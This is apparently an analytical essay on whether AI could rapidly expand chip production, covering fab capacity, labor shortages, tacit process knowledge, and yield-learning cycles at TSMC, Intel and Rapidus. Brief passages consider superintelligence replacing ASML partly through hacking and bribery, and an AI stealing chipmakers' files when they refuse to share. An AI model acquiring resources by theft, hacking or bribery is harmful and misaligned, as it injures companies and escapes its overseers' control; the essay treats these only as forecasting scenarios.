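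The 14% baseline is also a forecast of what chip companies will choose to build, not a physical limit, and they have since chosen to build more. TSMC shipped 28.1% more wafers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Culpium's newsletter column *TSMC to Musk* (2026). At that rate output would double in 2.8 years, which is faster than Coleman expects with AI that can do all office work. The figure covers one company in one quarter and includes older kinds of chips, and some of the gain came from using existing lines more fully. But TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is also about 50% higher than its 2025 spending, which Nenni's *TSMC to Elon Musk* (2026) puts at $40–41 billion. An estimate that adds a fifth or so to the baseline can't be more reliable than the baseline itself, which changes a great deal with demand.

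The supply of AI chips can grow faster than leading-edge capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. (A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, and logic chips do calculations rather than store data.) The same four companies used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to logic. If other customers gave up all their wafers, output of AI chips could grow about eightfold without a new leading-edge fab, though memory and packaging would have to expand to match. Coleman's estimate leaves out these three doublings because he counts only fab capacity. The possible increase is probably smaller by now, since AI takes a growing share of TSMC's output.

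### Whether skilled people are the limit

Coleman does not think a shortage of skilled workers will limit chip production for long. He cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, which forecasts that 39% of technician jobs in US chip factories could be vacant by 2030, and the consultancy McKinsey, which estimates a shortfall of 90,000 technicians. But people can train for entry-level jobs in eight to ten weeks and qualify fully as technicians in two years. He sees the shortage as an organizational problem that money can solve, and thinks AI could help by designing better courses.

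This makes his case unusual, because one of the main alternatives focuses on people rather than machines. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that shortages of skilled workers would hold back chip manufacturing over the next decade. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to give the world more than 10^36 operations of total computing by 2034. They present this as evidence against some scenarios in which AI transforms the world soon, although they still consider a significant expansion plausible.

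Their conclusion sounds like Coleman's but has the opposite implication if AI can do the work itself. If skilled people are the bottleneck, AI and robots with the same skills would remove it, and chip output could grow much faster. If the bottleneck is the supply of tools or the time it takes to process wafers, more skilled labor won't help much. Skeptics can't simply combine the two arguments, because the more chipmaking is limited by a shortage of skilled people, the more AI could speed it up.

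Toolmakers need skilled people too, but the ten-week training Coleman describes is for technicians who run and repair equipment in fabs. An engineer who can align the optics of an EUV machine, or find the cause of a rare defect, takes much longer to train. Coleman assumes AI would do the engineers' thinking, but people or robots would still have to do the toolmakers' hands-on work.

It is tempting to argue that labor can't matter much because it is a small part of the cost of making chips. That doesn't follow. Economists often describe production with the formula

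Y = L^0.25 × K^0.75

where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as buildings and tools, and labor receives a quarter of the income. Here ten times as much labor raises output by 78% with no extra capital, and a hundred times as much more than triples it. The formula assumes, however, that extra workers can always make up for missing machines to some degree. Nobody can print the finest patterns by hand, however many technicians a fab employs. If each wafer needs a fixed amount of time on an EUV machine, then extra labor raises output only by keeping the machines running for more of the day or by making more machines. The share of labor in the cost can't tell us which description is closer to the truth.

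### "No shortcuts"

C.C. Wei of TSMC is the best-known practitioner to insist that new fabs take years. He estimated three to five years in April 2026, when an analyst asked him about Terafab, which Elon Musk plans to build with Intel's help. Wei added that the rules of the business had never changed, and that a rival needs leading technology, excellent manufacturing, customers' trust and good service. At TSMC's annual meeting in June, a shareholder raised Musk's goal of a million wafers a month. Wei wished Musk "good luck" and said that the project would take "quite long", according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. Musk intends to start with 100,000 wafers a month, and TSMC took 37 years to reach a million, as Culpium notes.

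Wei has a commercial interest in saying this. In the same answer, quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor but Says No Shortcuts Exist*, he described Intel and Tesla as both customers and competitors. If the warning discourages Musk, TSMC keeps his orders. Extra capacity elsewhere would also give TSMC's customers more bargaining power in the next downturn, which is why Culpium suggests the warning may partly be "psyops".

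His figures still plausibly describe today's fabs. They fit TSMC's second Arizona fab, and practitioners with less at stake give similar ones. Nenni, who has spent more than 40 years in the semiconductor industry, fully endorses Wei's warning. An analyst outside the companies, quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026), expects Terafab to take five to ten years.

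But Wei was comparing TSMC with a newcomer that would also rely on human engineers, and no one had asked him what would happen if AI did the engineering. "No shortcuts" is good evidence that money and determination can't cut the time a fab takes to months, since TSMC has plenty of both. We can infer very little from it about machines that are better at engineering than anyone at TSMC. The same limit applies to a remark by Y.J. Mii, the company's co-chief operating officer, who said in September 2026 that advanced processes have no ready-made answers (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*). If so, even the best process engineers have to find the answers by trying things, but AI might need fewer tries.

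Wei also said that TSMC plans its capacity around what customers want, not what competitors do. This gives some support to Carl Shulman's point that chip companies hold back because expansion is risky. Part of the slow growth in capacity is a business decision, which could change without new technology. Business decisions are a weaker explanation for why a single fab takes three to five years, because a company that has already spent $20 billion wants its fab to earn money as soon as possible.

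Practitioners also argue from the chip industry's history. For decades, better chips have helped engineers design the next generation, control the tools and analyze defects. This is a mild version of the feedback loop the modelers describe, and although the industry grew faster than the world economy, its growth didn't keep speeding up. Its equipment is also highly specialized. An etching machine can't print patterns, so a company switching to a new way of making chips can't simply reuse its old tools. Engineers in such a mature industry also usually have more ideas than wafers to test them on.

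The modelers can answer that computers have only assisted the people in this loop, while AI and robots could replace them. A fixed number of human engineers limits the pace even as chips improve, but if the engineers are AIs, more chips also mean more engineers. We can't judge from past growth how much difference this would make, but the shortage of wafers for testing would remain.

### Practitioners who see room to go faster

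Some practitioners expect chip output to grow faster, but usually not by building new fabs faster. In April 2026 TSMC said it was converting tools from its 5-nanometer lines to make 3-nanometer chips, and closing two older fabs that use smaller wafers to free up space for advanced production. It was also adding 3-nanometer capacity years after the process launched, which it had not done with earlier processes once they reached their planned size. Such measures avoid the slowest steps because the buildings or tools already exist, but the company can only use them until it has converted everything worth converting.

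TSMC has also tried to get new tools sooner. Wei told investors in April that it was pulling in all the equipment it could and that supply was still very tight. Three months later, the company said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with its tool suppliers well in advance. Both statements can be true, because a company that plans with its suppliers will ask for about as many tools as they can deliver. The absence of a bottleneck therefore doesn't mean that the suppliers could support much faster growth.

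Practitioners who publicly predict that a leading-edge fab could be built in months are very hard to find. This is weaker evidence against such speeds than it seems, because few practitioners have written about AI that does their jobs better than they do. Coleman is one of the few who consider robots at all, and he doesn't consider anything close to vastly superhuman AI.

Musk, an outsider, is the most prominent person to challenge the industry's habits. He says he has visited the fabs of TSMC and Samsung and found that they don't use custom-made equipment, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* ("TSMC's chairman draws a line with Musk: 'We will run Terafab'"). He argues that Tesla is very good at making its own. He plans to start Terafab with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers, and build custom machines wherever a bottleneck appears. The plan has no results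 yet, but if a modified tool could handle twice as many wafers, the same number of tools would provide twice the capacity, which would ease the constraint that Coleman's argument depends on most.

Musk also seems to want help from people who have done it before. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was talking to a customer that plans to build a Terafab. He was open to different forms of ownership and cooperation but said TSMC would have to run the fab itself. A week earlier, Musk had said his own companies would build and operate it. 박 reports that people in the industry see a risk in letting Musk's engineers near the tools and processes, because the engineers could learn chipmakers' most closely guarded know-how and become competitors.

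## Whether unwritten process knowledge would hold AI back

One objection to the modelers is that an AI may lack the know-how that chipmakers want to keep from Musk's engineers. A process recipe lists settings such as temperature, pressure and time for each step. Engineers who have run the line for years also know things the recipe may leave out, for example that one etching machine drifts after every cleaning, that a certain pattern of faults usually comes from a worn seal, or that one supplier's chemicals vary from batch to batch. An AI without this tacit process knowledge would have to learn it by running wafers.

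The objection assumes that the AI would start without the knowledge and would have no quicker way to get it. Whether that's true depends on why the knowledge is missing.

Engineers have never recorded some of their process knowledge, because they had no reason to or because they work by feel. An AI could get much of it by asking them questions and watching them work. Companies have recorded other knowledge but keep it secret, so the AI would need the owner's permission or would have to steal it. Nobody yet has the third kind of knowledge, such as how a newly installed tool will drift or which steps of a new process will interfere with one another. If everyone cooperated, the AI would need to run wafers only to learn this third kind.

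### Cotra and Lee on restarting the industry

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand everything it runs on, from mines to fabs, without any people. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

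Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI might get so good at learning new things that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

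Her point about training is stronger. In Lee's story, people vanish before anyone can ask them anything, whereas an AI that took over their work gradually could learn from them first. Lee partly grants this, since he allows that some AI might by then have the information the others need. But the profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain. When the moderator, Clara Collier, raised this, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of that work. Such robots could polish a mirror, but they wouldn't automatically know what the mirror maker has learned about polishing.

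Her point about trial and error partly supports the objection, because trying things in a fab means running wafers. It would answer Lee's objection only if AI needed far fewer trials than people do.

Neither of them is a chip practitioner, and Lee says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. He doesn't explain how he arrived at "decades." The history of the Chinese company SMEE supports him. SMEE has worked on lithography machines since 2002 and still can't deliver a production-ready tool for the front end of a 90-nanometer process, which leading chipmakers reached about two decades ago. However, Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML for most of that time, so they had little reason to help SMEE improve. People restarting an abandoned industry would have no other supplier to turn to, and they would have working machines to study.

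Richard Jones, a physicist, agrees with Lee about where the knowledge is. In *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, on his blog Soft Machines, he argues that nobody can learn how to build an advanced factory by asking a commercial language model, because the knowledge isn't on the internet. Much of it is in the heads of people who have built and run such a factory. But he expects operating data from the factory's machines to yield detailed process knowledge, which AI models could use.

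Jones notes that TSMC protects much of its process knowledge as trade secrets. The company tracks these secrets in a formal system and rewards the employees who develop them. Someone has to describe a secret to track it, so at least part of what outsiders call tacit knowledge is already in TSMC's files.

Recording more of this unwritten knowledge would be cheap compared with building a fab. TSMC had 84,000 employees in 2024. If an AI interviewed each of them for two hours a week for a year, the interviews would take about 5% of their working time. The interviews would miss whatever people didn't think to mention, but the AI could ask again when a fault appeared, as long as those people were still available.

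Intel has already started putting process knowledge into software. *Transforming Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI*, by Kalvari, Lotan and colleagues, describes a system that sorts failure patterns and lets engineers use knowledge from all of the company's fabs. Intel also combines simulations of its buildings, tools and processes with live factory data to catch problems before they reduce yield, according to ISES's *Optimizing Yield at Scale Using Digital Twins* (2025), a summary of a conference talk. Neither source indicates how much of the engineers' knowledge the systems lack.

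### When the owner wants to share

Companies can struggle to move even their own processes between plants. Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing at Intel and later became its chairman, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that the company once had six plants with nominally the same technology but different equipment and recipes, and that moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible". Intel called this problem "refsnart", or "transfer" spelled backward, according to Chip History's *Craig Barrett*.

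Barrett's solution, which Intel called Copy Exactly, was to make every factory identical, with the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. Gasser, an Intel engineer, reviewed an older Intel process in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998) and concluded that engineers had held back output by making uncontrolled improvements during the transfer. Gasser also reported that copying had raised output in three later generations.

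Copying a fab works even if nobody knows which details matter, so an AI with the same tools and materials could build a second fab without fully understanding the first. But Carl Shulman and Damon Binder expect AI to save time partly by switching to designs and equipment that are quicker to build, and every such change could bring back problems that the original fab had already solved. At least in the first fabs, an AI might have to choose between redesigning the factory to build it faster and copying it to keep its yield.

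*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found the same kind of loss across the industry. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only at the site where they develop it, so a company loses that knowledge when it moves the process into manufacturing. New processes went better when the development and manufacturing sites had duplicate equipment and were close together. New processes also drew scarce engineers away from older ones, which slowed learning there. AI could remove this last problem almost entirely, since a company with AI engineers would not be short of engineers.

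TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which makes 4-nanometer chips, is the best recent test of this question. TSMC had planned full production for 2024 but moved it to 2025. Taipei Times (2024) reported that too few available workers knew how to install the most advanced tools, and that the site also had safety and management problems. Yield was much less of a problem. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who headed TSMC's American business, said the fab's yield was 4% better than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. Volume production hadn't begun yet, but C.C. Wei expected it to start at the beginning of 2025 (quoted in Hawkins 2024).

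Both men were speaking for the company, and early production is a small sample. Wei was also more cautious in January 2026. Wang and Kuo reported in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* that he said key metrics in Arizona were approaching Taiwan's level, though he may have meant metrics other than yield. Even by this more cautious account, an American fab came close to Taiwan's performance within about a year of starting volume production.

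Arizona also gives a rough idea of how much delay a lack of experienced people can cause when the process's owner is willing to share what it knows. The fab was delayed by about a year, and only part of that came from missing skills. But TSMC was copying a process it already ran and could send people who knew it. Good yield also did not bring full output at once. The fab was still ramping in July 2026, 21 months after Cassidy's announcement, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). So even an AI that knew everything TSMC knows would not necessarily ramp a fab in months.

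### When the owner refuses

China is trying to build its own EUV machine without help from ASML, which owns the technology. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

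China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Sources told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. TrendForce (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers damaged an older ASML machine while studying it and had to ask ASML for help. If the report is right, the engineers couldn't put the machine back together even though they had started with a complete one.

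The project is also producing records that an AI could learn from. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them, and a camera above each desk films their work. A robot could learn from these films how to fit a component, though not why ASML chose a certain material.

The former ASML staff could not bring all the knowledge needed, because ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The mirrors take months to produce, and Reuters gives the lack of comparable optics as a main reason the prototype lags behind. The same gap affects older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a longer wavelength. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that China's flagship DUV tool uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

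Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, expect the remaining work to take much longer than the prototype did. Based on ASML's history, they add 12 to 14 years to the date of the Chinese prototype and get large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2039. They treat this as a starting point to be adjusted for other considerations. China can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin, but China's suppliers have less experience. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

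Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that superintelligence could replace ASML in under six months relies partly on hacking and bribery. Low and colleagues write that China has hacked ASML several times and hired people who worked there, yet years later it still lacks a machine that makes chips. The comparison is imperfect, because China has no superintelligence and ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. A company that could outbid ASML for those suppliers would have an easier time, but it would still have to get the documents and the people and then do a large amount of engineering, all within six months.

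### Companies with the same tools and worse yields

Samsung, Intel and TSMC all buy EUV machines from ASML, so differences in their yields must come largely from something other than those machines. Samsung had yield problems with its 5- and 4-nanometer processes, which date from around 2020. SemiWiki wrote in 2026 that Samsung had "reportedly" fixed them. Chipmakers keep yields secret, so outsiders can't say how long the yield gap lasted or how much of it came from missing know-how rather than, say, a harder design.

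Engineers can take some of this unwritten knowledge with them when they change companies. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, became a global player after Liang Mong Song arrived with other engineers from TSMC and Samsung, according to Low and colleagues. This took years, during which SMIC could still buy foreign tools.

A company can also lag behind rivals that hide very little. In the mid-1980s, Japanese chipmakers were far better at manufacturing than Intel. Barrett took planeloads of Intel executives to tour their factories. After about two years he concluded that the Japanese were applying statistics and engineering discipline and expecting more of their production lines, none of which was very sophisticated or secret. Intel trained the whole company in these methods and had improved dramatically by 1988 to 1990.

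Intel needed several years to catch up even though the necessary knowledge was in textbooks. Most of that time went into noticing the problem and getting thousands of people to work differently. AI should be much faster at this, because every copy can follow the same procedure from the first day. If much of what looks like secret know-how is really discipline in following known procedures, unwritten knowledge would be less of an obstacle to AI than it seems, but there is no good way to tell how much of TSMC's know-how today is discipline.

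### How much chipmakers learn from one another

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tried to measure how much know-how stays inside a company. They used quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips, from 1974 to 1992. Chips get cheaper to make as a company gains experience, mainly because yield rises. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much a company's experience depends on its own past output and how much on its rivals'. Their results come to roughly

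E = Q + 0.3 × R

where E is the company's experience with one generation of chip, Q is the number of those chips it has made and R is the number its rivals have made. Costs fell by about 20% each time E doubled.

A company therefore learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made. But its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips, so it learned more from their production than from its own. Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

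Suppose that five companies have each made a million chips and that a newcomer enters with an equally good factory. The formula gives these starting positions:

| | Experience, in millions of own chips | Cost compared with an existing company |
|---|---|---|
| Existing company | 2.2 | Same |
| Newcomer, learning only what usually spreads | 1.5 | 13% higher |
| Newcomer, with everything one company knows | 2.2 | Same |
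| Newcomer, with everything all five know | 5.0 | 23% lower |

The newcomer without special access could make up its disadvantage by producing 700,000 chips, if its rivals stood still. That is a real handicap, but overcoming it would take far less than decades. An AI that worked for every chipmaker at once could do better than any of them does alone, although competition law and the companies' own interests would probably prevent this.

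These figures probably overstate how much an outsider could learn from existing chipmakers today. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread, but they suggest joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and conversations between engineers. An AI company that relied on published information would miss most of that. Five of the seven generations they studied also predate the 1990s. Many companies made memory chips then, whereas three companies now own nearly all leading-edge fabs. The measurements are uncertain too. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for costs falling with time alone, the estimated learning rate for one generation dropped from 18% to about 1%. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies that make several products.

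Their most useful result for this dispute may be that experience with one generation helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven companies successfully entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation with no experience of the one before. So a newcomer with AI might not have to catch up on forty years of know-how. But for the same reason, TSMC's complete records of its present processes might help an AI less than one would hope with a process that nobody has run yet. Today's generations may share more tools and steps than those early memory chips did, which would make old records more valuable, but no comparable public data exist.

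### With a chipmaker's help and without it

Even if TSMC gave an AI all of its recipes, sensor data and fault reports, and let it question every engineer, the AI would not know how the particular tools in a new fab would behave or what would go wrong in a new process. It would also lack information that no sensor had captured, and it would need some way to do the manual work that experienced technicians do by feel. John Coleman thinks people can qualify as technicians within two years, which suggests that most of this manual work can be taught.

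These gaps look manageable for a copy of an existing fab. TSMC's Arizona fab reached good yields early with human engineers, and an AI with the same access should do at least as well. Unwritten knowledge would then be a minor reason why copying a fab takes years, and the remaining wafer runs would mostly be for tuning new tools. The gaps are much larger for a new process, since nobody at TSMC could fill them either.

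If no chipmaker would share its process knowledge, an AI would have to recruit former employees, steal files or rediscover the process. Each of these has taken people years. Fast digital AI would save time on analysis, but it would still need experiments to recover what chipmakers would not tell it. Vastly superhuman AI might need far fewer experiments, though no existing case shows how many fewer.

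Chipmakers would have good reasons to cooperate if the AI made their fabs more profitable, and they could keep their secrets from the AI company by running the AI on their own computers. Their cooperation would be enough to operate fabs. Building many more is harder, because TSMC's files don't cover how to build an EUV machine, and ASML's don't cover how to make Zeiss's mirrors. Low and colleagues note that ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers. Most of them make parts that others could learn to make, but if one like Zeiss refused to cooperate, it could delay the rest.

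## How many wafer runs it takes to reach good yield

Even an AI that had read all of TSMC's files would have to run wafers, because new tools and new processes go wrong in ways that nobody has recorded. The time this takes depends on how many learning cycles the fab needs and how long each one lasts. Better-chosen experiments could reduce the number of cycles. The length of each cycle depends mostly on how the owner designs and runs the fab.

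### How faults turn into yield

Suppose that tiny faults land on a wafer at random, with an average of D faults per square centimeter. A chip with an area of A square centimeters then has A × D faults on average. It works only if it has none, and the probability of that is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. The table below compares a small chip of 1 cm² with a large AI chip of 8 cm². About 65 of the large chips fit on a 300-millimeter wafer.

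| Faults per cm² | Yield of the small chip | Yield of the large chip | Working large chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.22 | 80% | 17% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |

So a process that makes phone chips reasonably well may be almost useless for large AI chips. The formula also implies that if a thousand steps contribute equally to defects, a 45% yield for the large chip requires each step to spoil fewer than one chip in 1,200.

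Poor yield matters less when chips are very valuable. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of a leading-edge wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. At that price, the wafer cost per working large chip is $700–1,000 at 45% yield and about $1,800–2,700 at 17%. Customers already pay far more than that for finished AI processors. In the economy the takeoff modelers describe, chipmakers would probably run fabs at full capacity long before yield was good. They would still lose output, since a fab at 17% yield makes only about three-eighths as many working chips as one at 45%.

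### Where the formula fails

Faults on real wafers cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles damages one part of a wafer and leaves the rest intact. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, cites earlier work in which the variance of the number of faults was ten times the mean. If faults were independent, the two would be equal.

Engineers often replace the formula with one that allows for clustering:

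Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and a very large α gives the original formula. With α = 2, the large chip's yield is 11% instead of 2% at 0.5 faults per cm², and 51% instead of 45% at 0.1. Clustering raises the yield because several faults often hit the same chip, which one of them would have ruined anyway.

Neither formula covers mistakes that affect every chip. If a pattern always prints badly, the yield is zero however clean the fab is. The formulas also leave out wafers that break or go through the wrong recipe. In the plants Bohn studied, the average share of wafers that survived the whole process ranged from below 80% to above 95%. But designers of large chips include spare circuits, so a chipmaker can often switch off the damaged part of a chip with one fault and still sell it.

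### The number of cycles and the length of each

Suppose a fab starts with 0.5 faults per cm² and needs six consecutive learning cycles of three months each to get down to 0.1. Now suppose that AI reduces the number of cycles to three and that a faster fab completes each one in six weeks.

| Hypothetical ramp | Three-month cycles | Six-week cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Six cycles | 18 months | 9 months |
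| Three cycles | 9 months | 4.5 months |

Together, the two changes cut the ramp by three-quarters. Either of them alone would leave it at nine months.

Reaching good yield in three cycles instead of six is a demanding assumption. The AI would have to remove about 42% of the remaining faults in each cycle, compared with about 24% if it had six cycles.

Faster analysis alone would save less time. Suppose that in a three-month cycle, wafers take ten weeks to move through the fab, and people take three weeks to analyze the results and decide what to change. An AI that did those three weeks of work instantly but chose the same experiments as people would still need six ten-week cycles, or about 14 months.

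Running more wafers at once doesn't shorten a cycle either. Ten times as many wafers give ten times as much data, but the data still takes three months to arrive. The extra wafers can reduce the number of cycles if engineers have many separate ideas to test, since they can test them all in one cycle. They help much less when one fault hides another. If a bad etching step ruins every chip on the wafer, engineers can't see what a later step is doing until they fix the etching.

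Real fabs overlap their cycles, but the arithmetic still holds for any chain of experiments in which each depends on the previous result.

### How short a cycle can get

Japan's state-backed chipmaker Rapidus has made speed its main selling point. It is trying to start 2-nanometer production at its first fab, in Hokkaido. According to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), the company says it can cut the cycle time from the typical 120 days to 50. It promises 15 days for priority lots, which go to the front of every queue.

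Chipmakers rarely publish how long a wafer would take if it never had to wait, but these figures give some idea. If a chip takes a thousand steps, 120 days works out to an average of almost three hours per step, 50 days to 72 minutes, and 15 days to 22 minutes, including the trip between machines. Not much of those 22 minutes can be waiting, so getting far below two weeks would probably require faster etching, heating and film growth, or fewer steps.

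Twenty-two minutes per step also suggests small lots. Fabs usually move wafers in carriers of 25. A machine that spends two minutes on each wafer takes 50 minutes to process a full carrier, and every wafer has to wait for the other 24.

A fab can also reduce waiting by keeping its machines less busy. A rough rule from queueing theory is

cycle time = bare time × (1 + v × u ÷ (1 − u))

where u is the share of the time that machines are busy and v measures how irregular the work is. As u gets close to 1, the wait grows without limit. Suppose the bare time is 15 days and wafers take 120 days when machines are busy 90% of the time. In that case v is about 0.78, and running the same machines 75% of the time would bring the cycle time down to 50 days. The fab would start a sixth fewer wafers. Early in a ramp, when most of the large chips don't work anyway, that is a cheap price for learning more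 than twice as fast.

Rapidus plans to get its speed by processing wafers one at a time at every step of building the transistors. Most chipmakers put wafers through some steps, such as cleaning and heating, in large batches. Rapidus's engineers can instead try a different setting on each wafer, and the fab feeds data on every wafer to AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

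The promised speedup, from 120 days to 50, is a 58% cut and seems to rest on an old calculation. Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus show a simulation in which processing every wafer singly cuts cycle time by 40%, or by 60% with 13 wafers to a carrier instead of 25. The slides credit the simulation to a 2000 paper by A. Koike, presumably Rapidus's current chief executive. Leading-edge processes have changed a great deal since then, so a measured cycle time from Hokkaido would be much better evidence.

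One drawback, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, is that some tools handle fewer wafers per hour this way, which makes chips more expensive and could lengthen cycle times in volume production. A chipmaker can compensate by buying more tools, but that doesn't help if tool supply limits the industry.

### Sixteen months at Rapidus

Rapidus put its first lot of wafers into the fab in June 2025 and had working 2-nanometer transistors 12 days later, according to Converge Digest.

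In November 2026, Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM, the fast memory built into processor chips, according to unnamed sources cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) ("Japanese chip start-up Rapidus may miss its production date"). The sources said Rapidus had needed stable SRAM by the summer and was at least several months behind. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) likewise contrasts working transistors with memory cells that don't work.

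The reason is partly statistical. An advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, each made of several transistors. If it has 300 million cells and one in a million fails, the average chip will have 300 bad cells. For 45% of chips to have no bad cells, fewer than three cells in a billion can fail. Spare cells relax this requirement, but making a few good transistors on a test wafer is still far from meeting it.

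About 500 days passed between the first lot and the reports about SRAM. If Rapidus had completed a cycle every 50 days, it would have had time for ten. Either its cycles are longer than it promised, or ten weren't enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because Rapidus hasn't published its actual cycle times or any yield figure. They also don't know how much AI it used to choose its experiments.

*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the company's reply that it still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2027. Three weeks later, Nikkei reported that only standard chips would arrive on that schedule, and that high-performance chips for AI data centers would follow in fiscal 2028 or later. According to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), a Rapidus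 executive blamed growing demands from customers. The delay suggests that a fab built for fast learning can still take well over a year to learn a new process. It doesn't mean that short cycles are useless, because a new company with a new process was always likely to have trouble.

### Why one cycle teaches so little

If engineers could see every problem in the first batch of wafers, they would need only one or two cycles. Several things prevent this.

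Steps interfere with one another. The chip processes Bohn described had several hundred steps, about 1,000 settings that engineers could control, and about as many environmental conditions. The settings alone form almost 500,000 pairs, any of which might matter. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film on which an EUV machine prints its pattern, is a current example. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a 2026 review, describes how the film's formation depends on its chemistry, the shapes that earlier steps have left on the wafer, and slow drift in the equipment. An engineer who tuned the film on a flat test wafer could miss the last two.

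Other faults are too rare to show up in a small test. If a problem ruins one wafer in a thousand, a lot of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of containing a ruined wafer, and the fab has to run about 3,000 wafers to be 95% sure of seeing one. Starting more wafers each month reveals these faults sooner. Rapidus plans to start production at around 6,000 wafers a month, so it would start 3,000 in about two weeks, at a cost of perhaps $60 million if each were worth $20,000. But if the problem comes from a part that wears out after four months, the fab has to run for four months to see it, however many wafers it starts.

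The results are also noisy, and Bohn measured how much this slows engineers down. He collected the yield of every wafer in a sample of batches from five chip plants. Engineers usually test a change by splitting a batch of 25 wafers just before the step they want to change. Half the wafers get the old recipe and half get the new one, then all go through the rest of the process together. If the new half has the higher average yield, the change looks like an improvement.

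Bohn simulated thousands of these tests by drawing wafers at random from the real batches. A change that raised yield by 3%, a good result for a plant past its first year, looked like a failure 18.5% of the time in the best plant and 40.5% of the time in the worst. A coin toss would miss it 50% of the time, and for a 1% improvement every plant did only slightly better than that.

Using more wafers makes small improvements easier to detect. Bohn calculated that the best plant needed 41 batches to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, while the worst needed 630. At 20 batches a week, a common rate for one product, 41 batches take about two weeks to produce and 630 take more than seven months.

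The number of batches needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the improvement:

batches needed ∝ (noise ÷ improvement)²

A 3% improvement therefore takes a ninth as many batches as a 1% improvement, or about 5 in the best plant and 70 in the worst. This is why yield usually rises fast at first, when there are large problems to fix, and then slowly.

An AI that runs the same test in the same plant and looks only at the final yield is bound by this formula, however intelligent it is. But it could measure wafers right after the step being tested, which avoids the noise that hundreds of later steps add. It could also reduce the noise itself, and Bohn's data suggest that there is room for this. One of his plants, a foreign subcontractor that hadn't yet qualified for production, needed 50 batches to detect a 1% improvement. An American plant in the same study, a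 year after it had started making its product, needed 365. Halving the noise cuts the number of wafers needed by three-quarters, even if the AI has no better ideas about what to test.

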